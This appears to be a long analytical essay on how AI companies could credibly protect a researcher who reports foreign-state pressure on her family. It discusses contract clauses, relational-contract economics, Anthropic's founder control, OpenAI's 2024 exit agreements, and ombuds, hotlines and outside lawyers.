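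Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In *Diaz v. Transatlantic Reinsurance* (2016), Ileana Diaz reported a possible conflict of interest involving an executive and said she suffered retaliation. A federal judge in New York dismissed her contract claim because the company's code of conduct stated that it did not create a contract. Zuckerman Law's *Does the breach of an anti-retaliation policy in a Code of Ethics* treats this as a rejection of Cooper's reasoning, though the firm, which represents whistleblowers, still thinks it could persuade courts in other places. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, later rejected an employee's argument that J.P. Morgan's code of conduct was an employment contract.

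Law firms that advise employers treat the case as a warning. Barnes & Thornburg's *When Is a Disclaimer Not a Disclaimer* describes Cooper's ruling as a little-recognised exception that left the disclaimer valid in general. Ogletree Deakins told employers that most courts had not found that anti-retaliation policies create contractual rights, but advised them to check whether their policies conflict with their disclaimers and to reconsider the risk of keeping those policies. An employee's win on an implied contract may therefore lead other companies to weaken their promises. An express contract avoids this problem because the company has chosen to be bound.

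### A clause for the researcher

The company could put the following terms in a short agreement, signed by the researcher and an officer with authority to change her at-will status. The company should offer the same agreement to all staff. Otherwise she would have to ask for it, which might reveal that she expects a foreign state to contact her.

1. *This agreement protects you from the moment you tell the Company, in good faith, that someone who may be acting for a foreign state has approached you or your family. You do not need proof. It also protects you if you report small mistakes you made before you understood who was asking.* This is the trigger, and it covers the visit to the researcher's parents.

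2. *The Company will not, because of your report, dismiss you, reduce your pay, duties or access, delay your shares, withdraw your visa sponsorship or harm your prospects elsewhere. It may limit your access for up to 90 days while it investigates, on full pay and with your shares still vesting.* The list covers the quieter penalties as well as dismissal. The exception gives the security team time to act without letting a temporary restriction become permanent.

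3. *Your employment is otherwise at will. If this agreement conflicts with your offer letter, the handbook or any disclaimer, this agreement prevails.* This deals with the kind of disclaimer that defeated Jennifer Scott's claim against Merck.

4. *The Company cannot change or end this agreement unless you agree in a signed document that names it. No change affects a report you have already made.* Without this term the company might argue that it could withdraw the promise after reasonable notice, as Pacific Bell did. The requirement to name the agreement also prevents her from giving up her protection by accident when she signs a new offer letter after a promotion.

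5. *If the Company dismisses you in breach of this agreement, it will pay you one year's salary, and the shares due to vest over the next two years will vest immediately. You keep both even if you find another job.* She would not have to prove how long she would have stayed or what her shares were worth. For lesser penalties, the agreement could set smaller sums.

6. *The Company will pay for a lawyer of your choice, up to a stated limit, whether you win or lose.* In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, and few people can afford a long case just after losing their job. The drafting needs care, because under section 1717 of the California Civil Code a one-sided right to legal fees in a contract dispute belongs to whichever side wins. A careless version could leave her paying for the company's lawyers.

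7. *A retired judge chosen jointly by you and the Company will decide within 90 days whether it broke this agreement. The Company must show that it had another reason for what it did. Until the decision, your employment, pay and vesting continue. You may go to court instead.* This takes the decision away from the managers who wanted her to leave. It also keeps her employed while she waits, which is particularly useful to someone whose visa depends on the job.

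8. *The Company will not merge, sell its business or transfer its research staff to another company unless that company agrees in writing to honour this agreement.* In a merger the surviving company normally takes over existing contracts, but a buyer of assets may leave them behind. AI companies have also hired a rival's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024.

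### What the clause would be worth

Ordinary contract damages would often leave the researcher with much less. A court tries to put her where she would have been if the company had kept its promise, then deducts what she earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort. Because she was an at-will employee, the court has to guess how long she would have kept the job. The company will also argue that it owes her nothing for the unvested shares she forfeited.

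The following figures are hypothetical. The researcher earns $300,000 a year and has $3.6 million of unvested shares, which vest at $100,000 a month for three years. The company dismisses her because of her report. Six months later she finds a job with the same salary but only $40,000 a month in shares. In the first two columns, a court assumes she would have stayed for one more year, and her lawyer takes a third of the award. The share price does not change.

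| | Damages including shares | Damages excluding shares | Fixed compensation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Shares | $1,200,000 | $0 | $2,400,000 |
| Deduction for new job | −$390,000 | −$150,000 | $0 |
| Award | $1,110,000 | $150,000 | $2,700,000 |
| Her lawyer's share | −$370,000 | −$50,000 | $0 |
| She keeps | $740,000 | $100,000 | $2,700,000 |

She would have received $4.5 million over the three years if she had stayed. Her new job pays $1.95 million over the same period, so she has lost $2.55 million. Fixed compensation slightly more than covers that loss, whereas ordinary damages cover less than a third of it, even when the court counts her shares. She would also get ordinary damages only after a lawsuit that might take years.

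Most of the difference comes from the shares. An employee paid almost entirely in salary would gain much less from the clause, since ordinary damages would replace more of what she lost. If the share price doubled after the dismissal, the researcher would also benefit from the increase, because the clause gives her the shares rather than a sum based on their old value.

### Objections to the clause

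Sceptics can object that she may want her job more than the money, and courts very rarely order a company to keep employing someone. In California, section 3390 of the Civil Code bars such orders for personal service. The clause partly addresses this by requiring the company to keep her employed until the retired judge has decided. But if the company dismisses her anyway, she can claim money, which will not replace a visa or her place on a research team.

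A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could also decide that it was worth paying the researcher $2.7 million to remove what it saw as a security risk. The clause would not stop a chief executive who was determined to dismiss her, but it could stop a security officer or research manager, who would have to explain the payment to someone senior. If the company did pay, she would recover most of her financial loss, which matters more to her decision than whether the payment hurt the company.

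Courts refuse to enforce penalties, which limits how far a contract can raise the sum to deter a rich company. Under section 1671 of the California Civil Code, a sum agreed in advance is generally valid unless the side challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. A payment of $50 million to the researcher would probably fail this test, because it would bear no reasonable relationship to any loss the parties could have expected. The $2.7 million is much easier to defend, because it follows her salary and vesting schedule and is close to her likely loss. To challenge it, the company would also have to argue that its own promise had been unreasonably generous, which would embarrass it in front of everyone else who had signed the same agreement.

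Companies can reasonably object that a poor performer might report a vague encounter with a stranger to avoid dismissal. Requiring good faith helps only a little, because a hunch is hard to disprove. Honest performance records from before any report protect a company better. Even so, the company will sometimes have to pay a lawyer to fight a meritless claim. If reports are as valuable as companies suggest, this is a modest cost.

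Many employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator, so a company could break its promise several times without other employees finding out. The model clause lets the researcher choose a court, but she may prefer a private hearing because the foreign state could learn from a public case that she had reported its officials, putting her parents at risk. The company could instead agree to tell all staff each year how many claims employees had brought under the agreement and how many they had won, without naming anyone. In a small company even those numbers might identify her, so the company might have to combine several years or let an outside body publish totals for several companies.

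## The view that reputation and self-interest keep the promise

Employers keep many promises that no court would enforce. A manager who has told his team that good work will earn a discretionary bonus usually pays it, because the team would otherwise put in less effort next year. People who hold this view think the same motive can protect a researcher who reports foreign pressure, because the company will want reports next year too.

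Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines it as an informal agreement that rests on the value of future relationships. Either side may be tempted to break the agreement, and it lasts only while their future dealings are worth more than the gain from breaking it.

An earlier paper, Bull's *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (1987), models an employer that keeps its unwritten promises because of its reputation with its own workers, not its reputation in the wider labour market. This suits AI companies well, because only their own staff need to know how they treat people who report, not rivals, journalists or foreign states.

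### When breaking the promise costs more than it gains

Suppose that punishing the researcher would bring the company a one-off gain of G, mainly by removing her as a security risk. Let q be the chance that other staff learn of it, and d the weight the company puts on next year compared with this one. V now stands for the value of a year's reports from everyone else, not for the value of the researcher's own report. The company keeps its promise if

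G ≤ q × V × d/(1 − d)

If staff find out and stop reporting for good, the company loses V every year, starting next year. Those losses are worth dV, d²V, d³V and so on today, which add up to V × d/(1 − d). This total is multiplied by q because the company suffers the losses only if staff find out. In the earlier notation, G is the risk R that the company avoids by removing her, and the right-hand side is the reputational part of D, the damage from breaking the promise.

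With G = 10 and V = 2, small changes in the other two numbers decide the outcome:

| Chance that staff find out (q) | Weight on next year (d) | Expected loss | Promise |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 18 | Kept |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 | Broken |
| 1 | 0.7 | about 4.7 | Broken |

A company with d = 0.9 keeps its word only if staff have at least a 56 percent chance of finding out. In the second row, reputation falls 4.6 short, but a contract that the company expected to cost it at least that much would close the gap.

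The formula probably overstates the loss because it assumes that staff who hear of a punishment never report again. Some would still report out of loyalty or fear, and fewer staff would remember the punishment as people left. V should count only the reports the company would lose.

G also varies from case to case. When an engineer reports a pushy stranger at the gym, the company gains almost nothing by punishing him, so G might be 1 and the promise holds even at q = 0.3. The researcher's parents are within a foreign state's reach, and she works on unreleased models, so G might be 10 in her case. A company could treat dozens of people like the engineer well and still break its promise to her. Its good record in easy cases is therefore weak evidence for her, and she should ask how it has treated people in her position.

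### Colleagues who never hear of the report

The researcher would probably not tell her colleagues about the visit. Her parents still live where the officials can find them, and the security team would want her to keep quiet while it looked for similar cases. If the company later moved her to other work, her colleagues could not connect the transfer with a report they had never heard of, so q might be well below 0.3. Secrecy also hides good treatment, so a company that had looked after twenty staff who reported pressure would get little credit for it.

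Relational contracts usually work well even when a judge could not establish the facts, because both parties know what happened. The researcher will know that she has lost her access. But once the company has pushed her out, it needs reports from her colleagues instead, and they do not know what happened to her.

Even colleagues who find out may not react. Levin (2002) compared a firm's dealings with individual employees to its dealings with the workforce as a whole. If each employee judges the firm only by how it treats him, it can break its promise to a few people and keep the goodwill of the rest. It has much more to lose if the workforce treats a broken promise to one person as a broken promise to all. An American engineer with no relatives abroad might hear what happened to the researcher and reasonably decide that it would never happen to him. Her foreign-national colleagues would conclude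 that it could happen to them, and the company probably needs their reports most.

Staff also have to guess how much the company values their reports. Halac (2012) studied relational contracts where one side does not know what the relationship is worth, and observed that this value limits what anyone can credibly promise. A company that privately thinks most reports are a nuisance can publish the same promise not to punish staff as one that depends on them. Employees may not discover which kind they work for until someone reports something awkward for the company.

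### Publishing the record

The obvious remedy is for the company to publish each year how many people reported a foreign approach and what happened to them. A useful table would give the number who still had their job, access, pay and visa sponsorship a year later, next to the same figures for all staff. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether people who reported had fared worse than their colleagues, because people often leave AI companies.

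Suppose 15 percent of a company's staff leave in an ordinary year and 40 employees report an approach. About six of them would leave anyway. If the company forced out two more, the table would show eight departures, but chance alone would produce eight or more about one year in four. If only five employees reported, an honest company would still have to announce at least one departure in more than half of all years. Yearly figures can therefore expose a company that routinely punishes staff who report, but are unlikely to expose one that punishes only the two it finds most worrying, where the promise is weakest.

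Publication can also endanger the reporter, because the foreign state can read the table and knows whom it approached. If it approached one person at a company of 50, and the company's total goes from zero to one, the state's officials can be fairly sure that she told someone. Colleagues might also identify her if the table mentioned relatives abroad and only three people at the company had relatives in that country.

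A company can combine several years, as with figures on contract claims. It can also publish late or give no figure until it has at least ten cases. Pooling totals from several companies would better protect an employee who reports, but she could not then tell how her own employer behaves, and a company that punished people could hide among others that did not. Large companies should publish their own figures, because the danger is small and staff would at least learn whether punishment was common, but a company of 50 should not.

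Companies of any size can take an easier step and let staff who report foreign pressure tell colleagues how they were treated, even after they leave. Some would still stay silent to protect their families. But an exit agreement that forbids them to criticise the company lowers q directly, and a company that means to keep its promise has little reason to want one.

### New managers and new owners

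The weight on next year depends on who makes the decision. Suppose the company has d = 0.9, but its head of security expects a one-in-five chance of changing jobs each year and does not care what happens at the company after he leaves. His own weight on next year is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expected loss then falls to about 5.1, so he would punish the researcher even if everyone were certain to find out.

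Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, explained why people with short horizons may still behave well. In his model, a firm's name is an asset that passes from one owner to the next. Each owner buys the name, trades under it for a time, and can then sell it for the same price unless he has abused it, which makes it worthless. An owner who plans to leave next year therefore has a reason to keep the firm's promises this year.

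This only works if the next buyer can tell whether the seller abused the company's name. A buyer of an AI company could inspect its accounts and test its models, but would find it hard to put a price on how it had treated people whose reports were secret. The head of security has even less reason to protect the company's name, because he can't sell it.

A new owner might even profit from breaking the old promises. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) noted that shareholders gain when staff trust the firm's unwritten promises, but staff know that shareholders could later gain by breaking them. Shareholders can solve this by hiring trustworthy managers and making them hard to remove. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control against the managers' wishes, replaces them and keeps whatever the firm saves by abandoning their promises. Shleifer and Summers concluded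 that shareholders' gains from takeovers come partly at the expense of staff and others who had trusted the firm, and that takeovers may make employees trust companies less in the long run.

One of their examples was the airline TWA, whose unions accepted large pay cuts around the time Carl Icahn took it over. *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers* (1990), by Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach, later found that buyers were more likely to take surplus money out of a company's pension fund after a hostile takeover than after a friendly one, which fits the theory.

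Bhide (1988) found little sign that broken promises drove hostile takeovers. He judged that the takeovers had only two significant consequences, both good for the economy: companies sold off unrelated businesses they had bought, and some businesses passed from public to private ownership. But a study of how takeovers reshaped companies is unlikely to detect a broken promise to a single employee. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that such breaches were not the main purpose of takeovers than to the claim that they were rare.

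For the researcher, the motive matters less than the change of personnel. After a friendly sale or the appointment of a new chief executive, the people who made her the promise may be gone, and their successors may see her only as a security risk. A successor clause would keep a written promise in force, but the old managers' reputation would no longer back it.

### Founder control at Anthropic

If trustworthy managers are more credible when nobody can easily remove them, Anthropic's public offering matters, because it gave outside investors a large stake and they may be impatient. The company filed on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors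 for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its finances more favourably and puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion, but also estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

Investors have little formal power over Anthropic, though. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders own Class A shares, which can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote, no matter how many shares Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon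 Musk*). A hostile bidder could not gain control even by buying all the Class A shares.

This probably lengthens Anthropic's horizon, and the effect could be large. In the example with q = 0.3, raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 would increase the expected loss from 5.4 to 11.4, and the company would keep its promise. At q = 0.1, the loss would be only 3.8, which is too small for the company to keep it. Founder control can make up for some secrecy, but not for the near-total secrecy that the researcher might want for her parents' sake.

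The founders and the trust are also the ones who think long-term, and they are unlikely to decide whether the researcher keeps her access. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management. A security officer at Anthropic may think no further ahead than one anywhere else, unless the founders make clear that they will ask what happened to people who reported.

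Founder control can also end. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust has no end date, so the company would not suddenly fall under investors' control, but the researcher would be relying on directors who had never promised her anything.

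Entrenchment protects managers whether or not they keep their promises. Business Record's *University Research* describes theoretical and experimental work in which firms run by their owners were more prone to short-term temptation than firms run by separate professional managers. The subjects were playing a market game and had not founded a company with a public mission, so the result may not carry over to Anthropic, but it is still a reason not to assume that founders are more reliable than hired executives.

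Anthropic's staff have some formal standing. The company planned to issue Class E shares to employees other than the founders, which would carry votes on limited matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together could overrule the trust. A collective vote would do little for one researcher whose manager had moved her to another project. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects, which could include her. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over that duty, and unvested shares would not count towards the threshold.

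### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI's staff learned of exit terms that the company had kept quiet for years. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her reports and the response from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

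After Altman's apology, Piper's second Vox report described a leaked message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. Altman and other executives then took questions at a staff meeting on the Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the next day OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. In a statement that Quartz reproduced, it released former staff from their existing non-disparagement obligations unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

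The episode fits the theory closely. For about five years q was low, partly because the agreement forbade people to mention it. Once the agreement became widely known, OpenAI gave way within about a week. It had a lot to lose, because much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, and few would accept equity from a company that might take it back. But if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares, as it said, it gave up only the threat of doing so and lost no money.

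The reversal did not restore everyone's trust. In August 2024 US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about a whistleblower complaint to the SEC, and said he feared that OpenAI's agreements were stopping staff from going to regulators. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in an April 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was only one person and worked for a competitor, but he was still angry almost a year after the apology. A company that expects a prompt apology to repair most of the damage also has less reason to behave well beforehand. The research that Business Record describes found that firms are more likely to cheat when they know they can reform afterwards.

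Former OpenAI staff also had advantages that the researcher lacks. OpenAI had put its threat in writing and used similar documents for many people, so a journalist could obtain and compare them. A manager who quietly moves the researcher to a lesser project leaves no such document, and she has no large group of colleagues with the same complaint. Former OpenAI staff risked their shares by talking to a reporter. If the researcher did so, she would also reveal to the officials who visited her parents that she had informed on them.

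## The view that independent people and channels are needed

The researcher cannot safely tell a reporter or most of her colleagues about the visit, but she can tell an adviser who has agreed to keep it secret. Supporters of independent channels think she should do this before the company learns of it. She can then find out what a report would mean for her job and her visa while she can still decide not to make one.

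The person advising the employee has to be someone management cannot command. A sympathetic HR manager would probably have to tell the company that a foreign state is interested in her, and so would the company's own lawyers. Even the lawyer who handled her visa may be a poor choice, because one lawyer often represents both employer and employee in a sponsorship case.

An independent adviser may also know how the company treated people who reported earlier, which secrecy hides from other staff. Suppose eight people at the company have reported foreign approaches over five years and never told their colleagues. A lawyer who advised all eight could tell the researcher, with their consent and without naming them, that seven still had their jobs and their access a year after reporting. The company would get some credit for its record without publishing figures that the foreign state could read.

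### Four kinds of adviser

The company could provide an ombuds or an anonymous hotline run by a contractor, or pay for an outside lawyer who acts for the researcher. She could also go to an organisation with no tie to the company, such as AIWI or Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. The usual position in the United States is roughly as follows, though charters and contracts can change it.

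| | Ombuds | Contracted hotline | Outside lawyer | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Company | Company | Company | Usually donors |
| Who can dismiss the adviser? | Company | Company, by ending the contract | The employee, though the company can stop paying | Nobody at the company |
| What is recorded? | Nothing permanent | A written report, which the company receives | A file kept for the employee | Depends on the organisation |
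| Can a court compel disclosure? | Courts disagree | Usually | Very rarely | Usually, unless the adviser is acting as her lawyer |
| Does telling the adviser count as telling the company? | Normally no | Normally yes | No | No |

The last row affects her protection as well as her privacy. The model clause protects her "from the moment you tell the Company". If a manager heard of her visit to the ombuds and moved her to other work, the clause would not cover her, because she had not yet told the company anything. The company could fix this by extending the clause to anyone who seeks confidential advice about whether to report.

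### What an ombuds can and cannot promise

The International Ombuds Association, a professional body with almost 900 members, requires an ombuds to be independent, impartial, informal and confidential. Under its *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026), an ombuds reports to the most senior level of the organisation, carries out no formal investigations, keeps no permanent records that identify visitors, and has no authority to receive complaints on the organisation's behalf. If the researcher wants the company to know about her concern, she can give the ombuds permission to pass it on, but the ombuds may decline.

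An ombuds may explain the options to an employee who reports foreign pressure and press for a fair process, but is impartial and does not take her side. If the security team wants to cut off her access, she needs someone who will argue against it.

She should also check the exceptions to confidentiality. An ombuds may disclose what a visitor said if there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm. The International Ombuds Association's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) notes that companies may count a risk to sensitive proprietary information as such a risk, and that a threat to national security may oblige an ombuds to break confidentiality. An AI company could easily classify a foreign state's visit to a researcher's parents as either. She should therefore begin by asking hypothetically what the ombuds would do if an employee described such a visit. A company that wants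 people to use the office should state in the office's charter that a foreign approach is not, by itself, an imminent risk.

The International Ombuds Association's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026) warns that the ombuds may not control emails, phone logs and swipe-card records that could reveal a meeting. A security officer might be able to identify visitors to the ombuds's office just by checking the door records, so the researcher would do better to call from her own phone.

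An ombuds can use the title without following these standards. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) states that neither the association nor any government body requires an ombuds to hold a certificate, and that the standards have no real enforcement mechanism. According to the Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), the June 2026 draft would stop organisations from adopting only the parts they like, and would forbid retaliation against the ombuds or anyone who uses the office. But this rule would be a professional standard, so a researcher whose employer broke it would still need a contract or a statute to sue on.

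An ombuds can also be an at-will employee. In February 2026 Mark Patterson, the ombuds at Cal Poly Pomona, a public university in California, went to what he thought was a meeting about his office's progress. Uhlack (2026), in *Ombuds terminated*, reports that the university instead gave him a notice of removal and, because he was employed at will, no reason for it. Two months later, staff and students learned that the office was closing. An employer can also abolish the office. The Ombuds Blog's *New Administration Ends Department of State Ombuds Program* (2025) reported that the US State Department had put all its ombuds on leave while it dissolved the programme, about two months after advertising for three more.

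Both reports show that an ombuds may be no safer than the people who come for advice, though neither shows that the employer was punishing an ombuds for keeping a secret. A company can improve on this at little cost. Grand Valley State University's *Appointment, Renewal, and Evaluation of Employee and Student Ombuds Offices* says that the university should remove an ombuds only for neglect of duty or misconduct, and only through a fair process. An AI company could put the same terms in a five-year contract. It could also hire an ombuds from outside, which Howard (2022), in *What Is an Organizational Ombuds*, describes as less common, but a contractor who hopes for renewal also has a reason to please the company.

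### Kientzy, Carman and the ombuds privilege

If the researcher's case goes to court, one side may want to know what she told the ombuds. A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold evidence a court could otherwise demand. Federal judges can recognise new privileges, and in deciding whether to recognise one for an ombuds, they have tended to ask whether the speaker expected secrecy, whether the relationship depends on secrecy, whether society values the relationship, and whether disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court.

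In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas* (1991), a federal trial court in Missouri recognised a privilege for the aircraft maker's ombuds office. The office had received about 4,800 communications since 1985. The court reasoned that without confidentiality the office would be "just one more non-confidential opportunity for employees to air disputes".

Six years later, a federal appeals court heard a case involving the same company's ombuds. McDonnell Douglas had laid off Frank Carman and other managers in October 1992, and he sued for age discrimination. He asked for the notes that ombuds Therese Clemente held about him and layoffs in his division. The trial judge ruled that the ombuds privilege covered the notes, then decided the case for the company because Carman had too little evidence that its stated reasons for laying him off were a pretext.

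The Eighth Circuit reversed this in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997). Chief Judge Richard Arnold found no evidence that the ombuds settled disputes better than other methods, or of what the 4,800 communications had achieved. He also doubted that employees worry much about lawsuits when they decide whether to confide in an ombuds. He thought they were more likely to fear that the ombuds favours the company and will "tell management everything that the employee says", and that a privilege does not address this fear.

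Arnold's reasoning mostly fits the researcher, whose immediate worry is what her manager will decide next month. But he also thought people were unlikely to be deterred by the "dim prospect" of their words surfacing in someone else's case. This is less convincing for her, because if a colleague sued and obtained the ombuds's notes, the people who visited her parents might learn from the file that she had talked about them.

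Confidentiality can also work against the employee. In *Carman*, the employee wanted the ombuds's notes. If the company dismissed the researcher in a reorganisation, she might want the ombuds to confirm that she had visited before anyone planned the reorganisation. Under the association's standards, the ombuds would have destroyed any notes and would resist testifying, and she could not waive the confidentiality. She should therefore keep her own dated account somewhere the company cannot reach.

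The International Ombuds Association reads *Carman* narrowly. It says McDonnell Douglas had already closed the programme and did not defend the privilege vigorously, so an employer with better evidence might win. This is plausible, since Arnold wrote that the record before him did not justify a new privilege. But he also noted that apparently only two federal courts had ever recognised such a privilege for a corporate ombuds.

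Legal protection for an ombuds's confidentiality is no firmer in California. In 1995 a state appeals court gave some protection to mediation sessions run by an ombuds, based on the state constitution's right to privacy. But in 2017 the California Supreme Court required whoever asserts secrecy to justify it. California's rules would also apply if the researcher brought a state-law contract claim in federal court.

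Legislation could settle the matter. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged every state to adopt a model act that would bar courts from compelling an ombuds to disclose confidential information, except in cases of imminent harm or where the law expressly requires disclosure. The association warns in its report that until states adopt the act, a court might treat an ombuds as the employer's agent, in which case telling the ombuds could count as telling the company. In the following months, the bar association and the International Ombuds Association set up a joint taskforce to plan how to lobby the states.

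### What hotlines do well

A hotline contractor takes a report by phone or through a website and sends it to the company, without the reporter's name if the reporter prefers. Some systems also let the company and the reporter exchange messages while the reporter stays anonymous, and AIWI found that OpenAI's does. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI said that its policy did not provide for anonymous reporting, that reports went to HR or an outside authority, and that the team handling them needed management's approval to investigate. OpenAI listed an independent third party among those who could receive reports. Neither company listed an ombuds, though one who followed the standards would not accept formal reports.

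For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Soltes submitted inquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies, and at about a fifth of them he met obstacles that could have hampered a real report. The test measured access and response, not what happens to employees after they report. A company could inexpensively test its own hotline by having someone call twice a year, describe foreign pressure such as a visit to an employee's parents, and check whether the operator knows where to send the report.

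*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses more than a million reports obtained from NAVEX, a large hotline contractor, covering roughly a thousand public companies in the United States. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch associated a one-standard-deviation rise in use with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent lower settlements over three years.

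Better-run companies may attract more reports and fewer lawsuits, so the study does not prove that hotlines prevent trouble. But it is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign. A security chief who hears of no foreign approaches in a year should worry that staff are keeping quiet. Neither study is about foreign pressure, and most hotline reports are complaints about someone inside the company, who can be investigated without the reporter's help.

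### Why anonymity does not suit the researcher

If the researcher reports anonymously that officials visited her parents, the company can probably work out who she is. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, 60 of them from her country. Naming the city might narrow the 60 to nine, and adding that the officials asked about unreleased models might narrow them to two. The company could then restrict both people's access, which would also penalize a colleague who had never heard of the visit.

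She could leave out the details that identify her, but the company would then know only that foreign officials had visited an employee's family. That would justify little more than a general warning to staff. Without knowing who she was, the company could not check whether anyone had tampered with her accounts, ask what the officials said, help her decide what to tell her mother, or promise to keep sponsoring her visa.

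Anonymity also weakens her legal position. To win a retaliation claim, she would normally have to show that whoever punished her knew or suspected that she had reported. A manager who guessed correctly could deny it, and she would have no named report as evidence. An anonymous hotline therefore protects her less the more easily the company can identify her. It works better for the engineer at the gym, whose story could have happened to any of several hundred people.

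Reporting methods that give the employee deniability may help with the foreign state, but the company still has to know whom it is protecting.

### A lawyer of her own

Consulting an outside lawyer avoids most of these problems. What the researcher says to get legal advice is privileged, and the privilege belongs to her. A California court cannot set it aside merely because the evidence would be useful. The main exception is for a client who wants help committing a crime or fraud. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so an opposing lawyer could still ask her under oath whether the officials had visited.

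California's professional rules let a company pay for an employee's lawyer without becoming the client if the employee gives informed consent, the company does not interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the employee's information stays confidential. But a lawyer who gets twenty clients a year from one company has a reason not to upset it. The company can reduce this problem by letting staff choose their own lawyers, or by agreeing to a panel of lawyers that only an outside body can change.

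If the company receives a bill for three hours' advice to a named researcher, it knows almost everything it needs to retaliate. It should instead pay a fixed sum into a fund at the start of the year and be told only the total spent. At $800 an hour, three hours each for twenty employees would cost $48,000, less than two months of the researcher's salary.

Some of the lawyers the company funds will advise employees not to report, but those employees were probably nervous enough to keep quiet anyway. If several lawyers give this advice for the same reason, such as a disclaimer in the offer letter, the company can learn from the fund what it has to fix, without learning any names.

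### Organisations outside the company

An independent organisation is the only one of the four that the company neither pays nor can dismiss. AIWI offers grants towards insiders' legal defence, and its Contact Hub puts them in touch with specialist non-profits and lawyers who work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. Psst.org lets technology workers store information in an encrypted online safe while they decide what to do.

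These organisations exist mainly for people who think their employer is doing something wrong. Third Opinion would suit an engineer who wonders whether a model's behaviour is dangerous better than it would suit a researcher deciding whether to mention her parents. The researcher needs an employment lawyer who understands visas, and AIWI can help her most by helping her find one.

A conversation is unlikely to be privileged unless the other person is acting as her lawyer or helping her lawyer advise her. She should also describe the visit without discussing her work. Her confidentiality agreement probably covers the details of her project. AIWI's host organisation is also in Germany, so sending it controlled technical information could break export law.

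AI companies could jointly fund a small office to advise staff under foreign pressure. No single company could close it or dismiss its lawyers. The office might also notice patterns that none of the companies could see alone, such as the same two officials visiting the families of employees at three different companies. It would need its clients' permission before telling anyone.

### Advice first, then a name

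The researcher needs secrecy at the start and a named report in the end, so it makes sense to provide them in that order.

1. *Advice.* She calls an outside lawyer from her own phone on the day her mother tells her about the visit. The lawyer reads her offer letter, the security policy and her visa papers, and writes a dated note of what happened.

2. *An approach without a name.* The lawyer tells a senior officer of the company that an employee's family has had a visit from a foreign state, that nobody has yet asked the employee for anything, and that she has given nothing away. The lawyer does not mention the country or her team. The officer agrees not to try to identify her for the next three days.

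3. *Written terms.* The company signs an agreement protecting the person whom the lawyer will name. The terms can be those of the model clause. They lapse if the lawyer's account of her conduct turns out to be false in any important respect.

4. *The named report.* The lawyer sends her report in writing, with the date and time. From then on, the company cannot plausibly deny that it knew, and the security team can start to help her and her parents.

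5. *Checks afterwards.* The lawyer asks her after three, six and twelve months whether her work, pay or access has changed, and raises any problem with the officer who signed.

This order helps with the time inconsistency that makes the company's promise doubtful, because at the third step the company still lacks the information and has a reason to accept terms it might refuse a week later.

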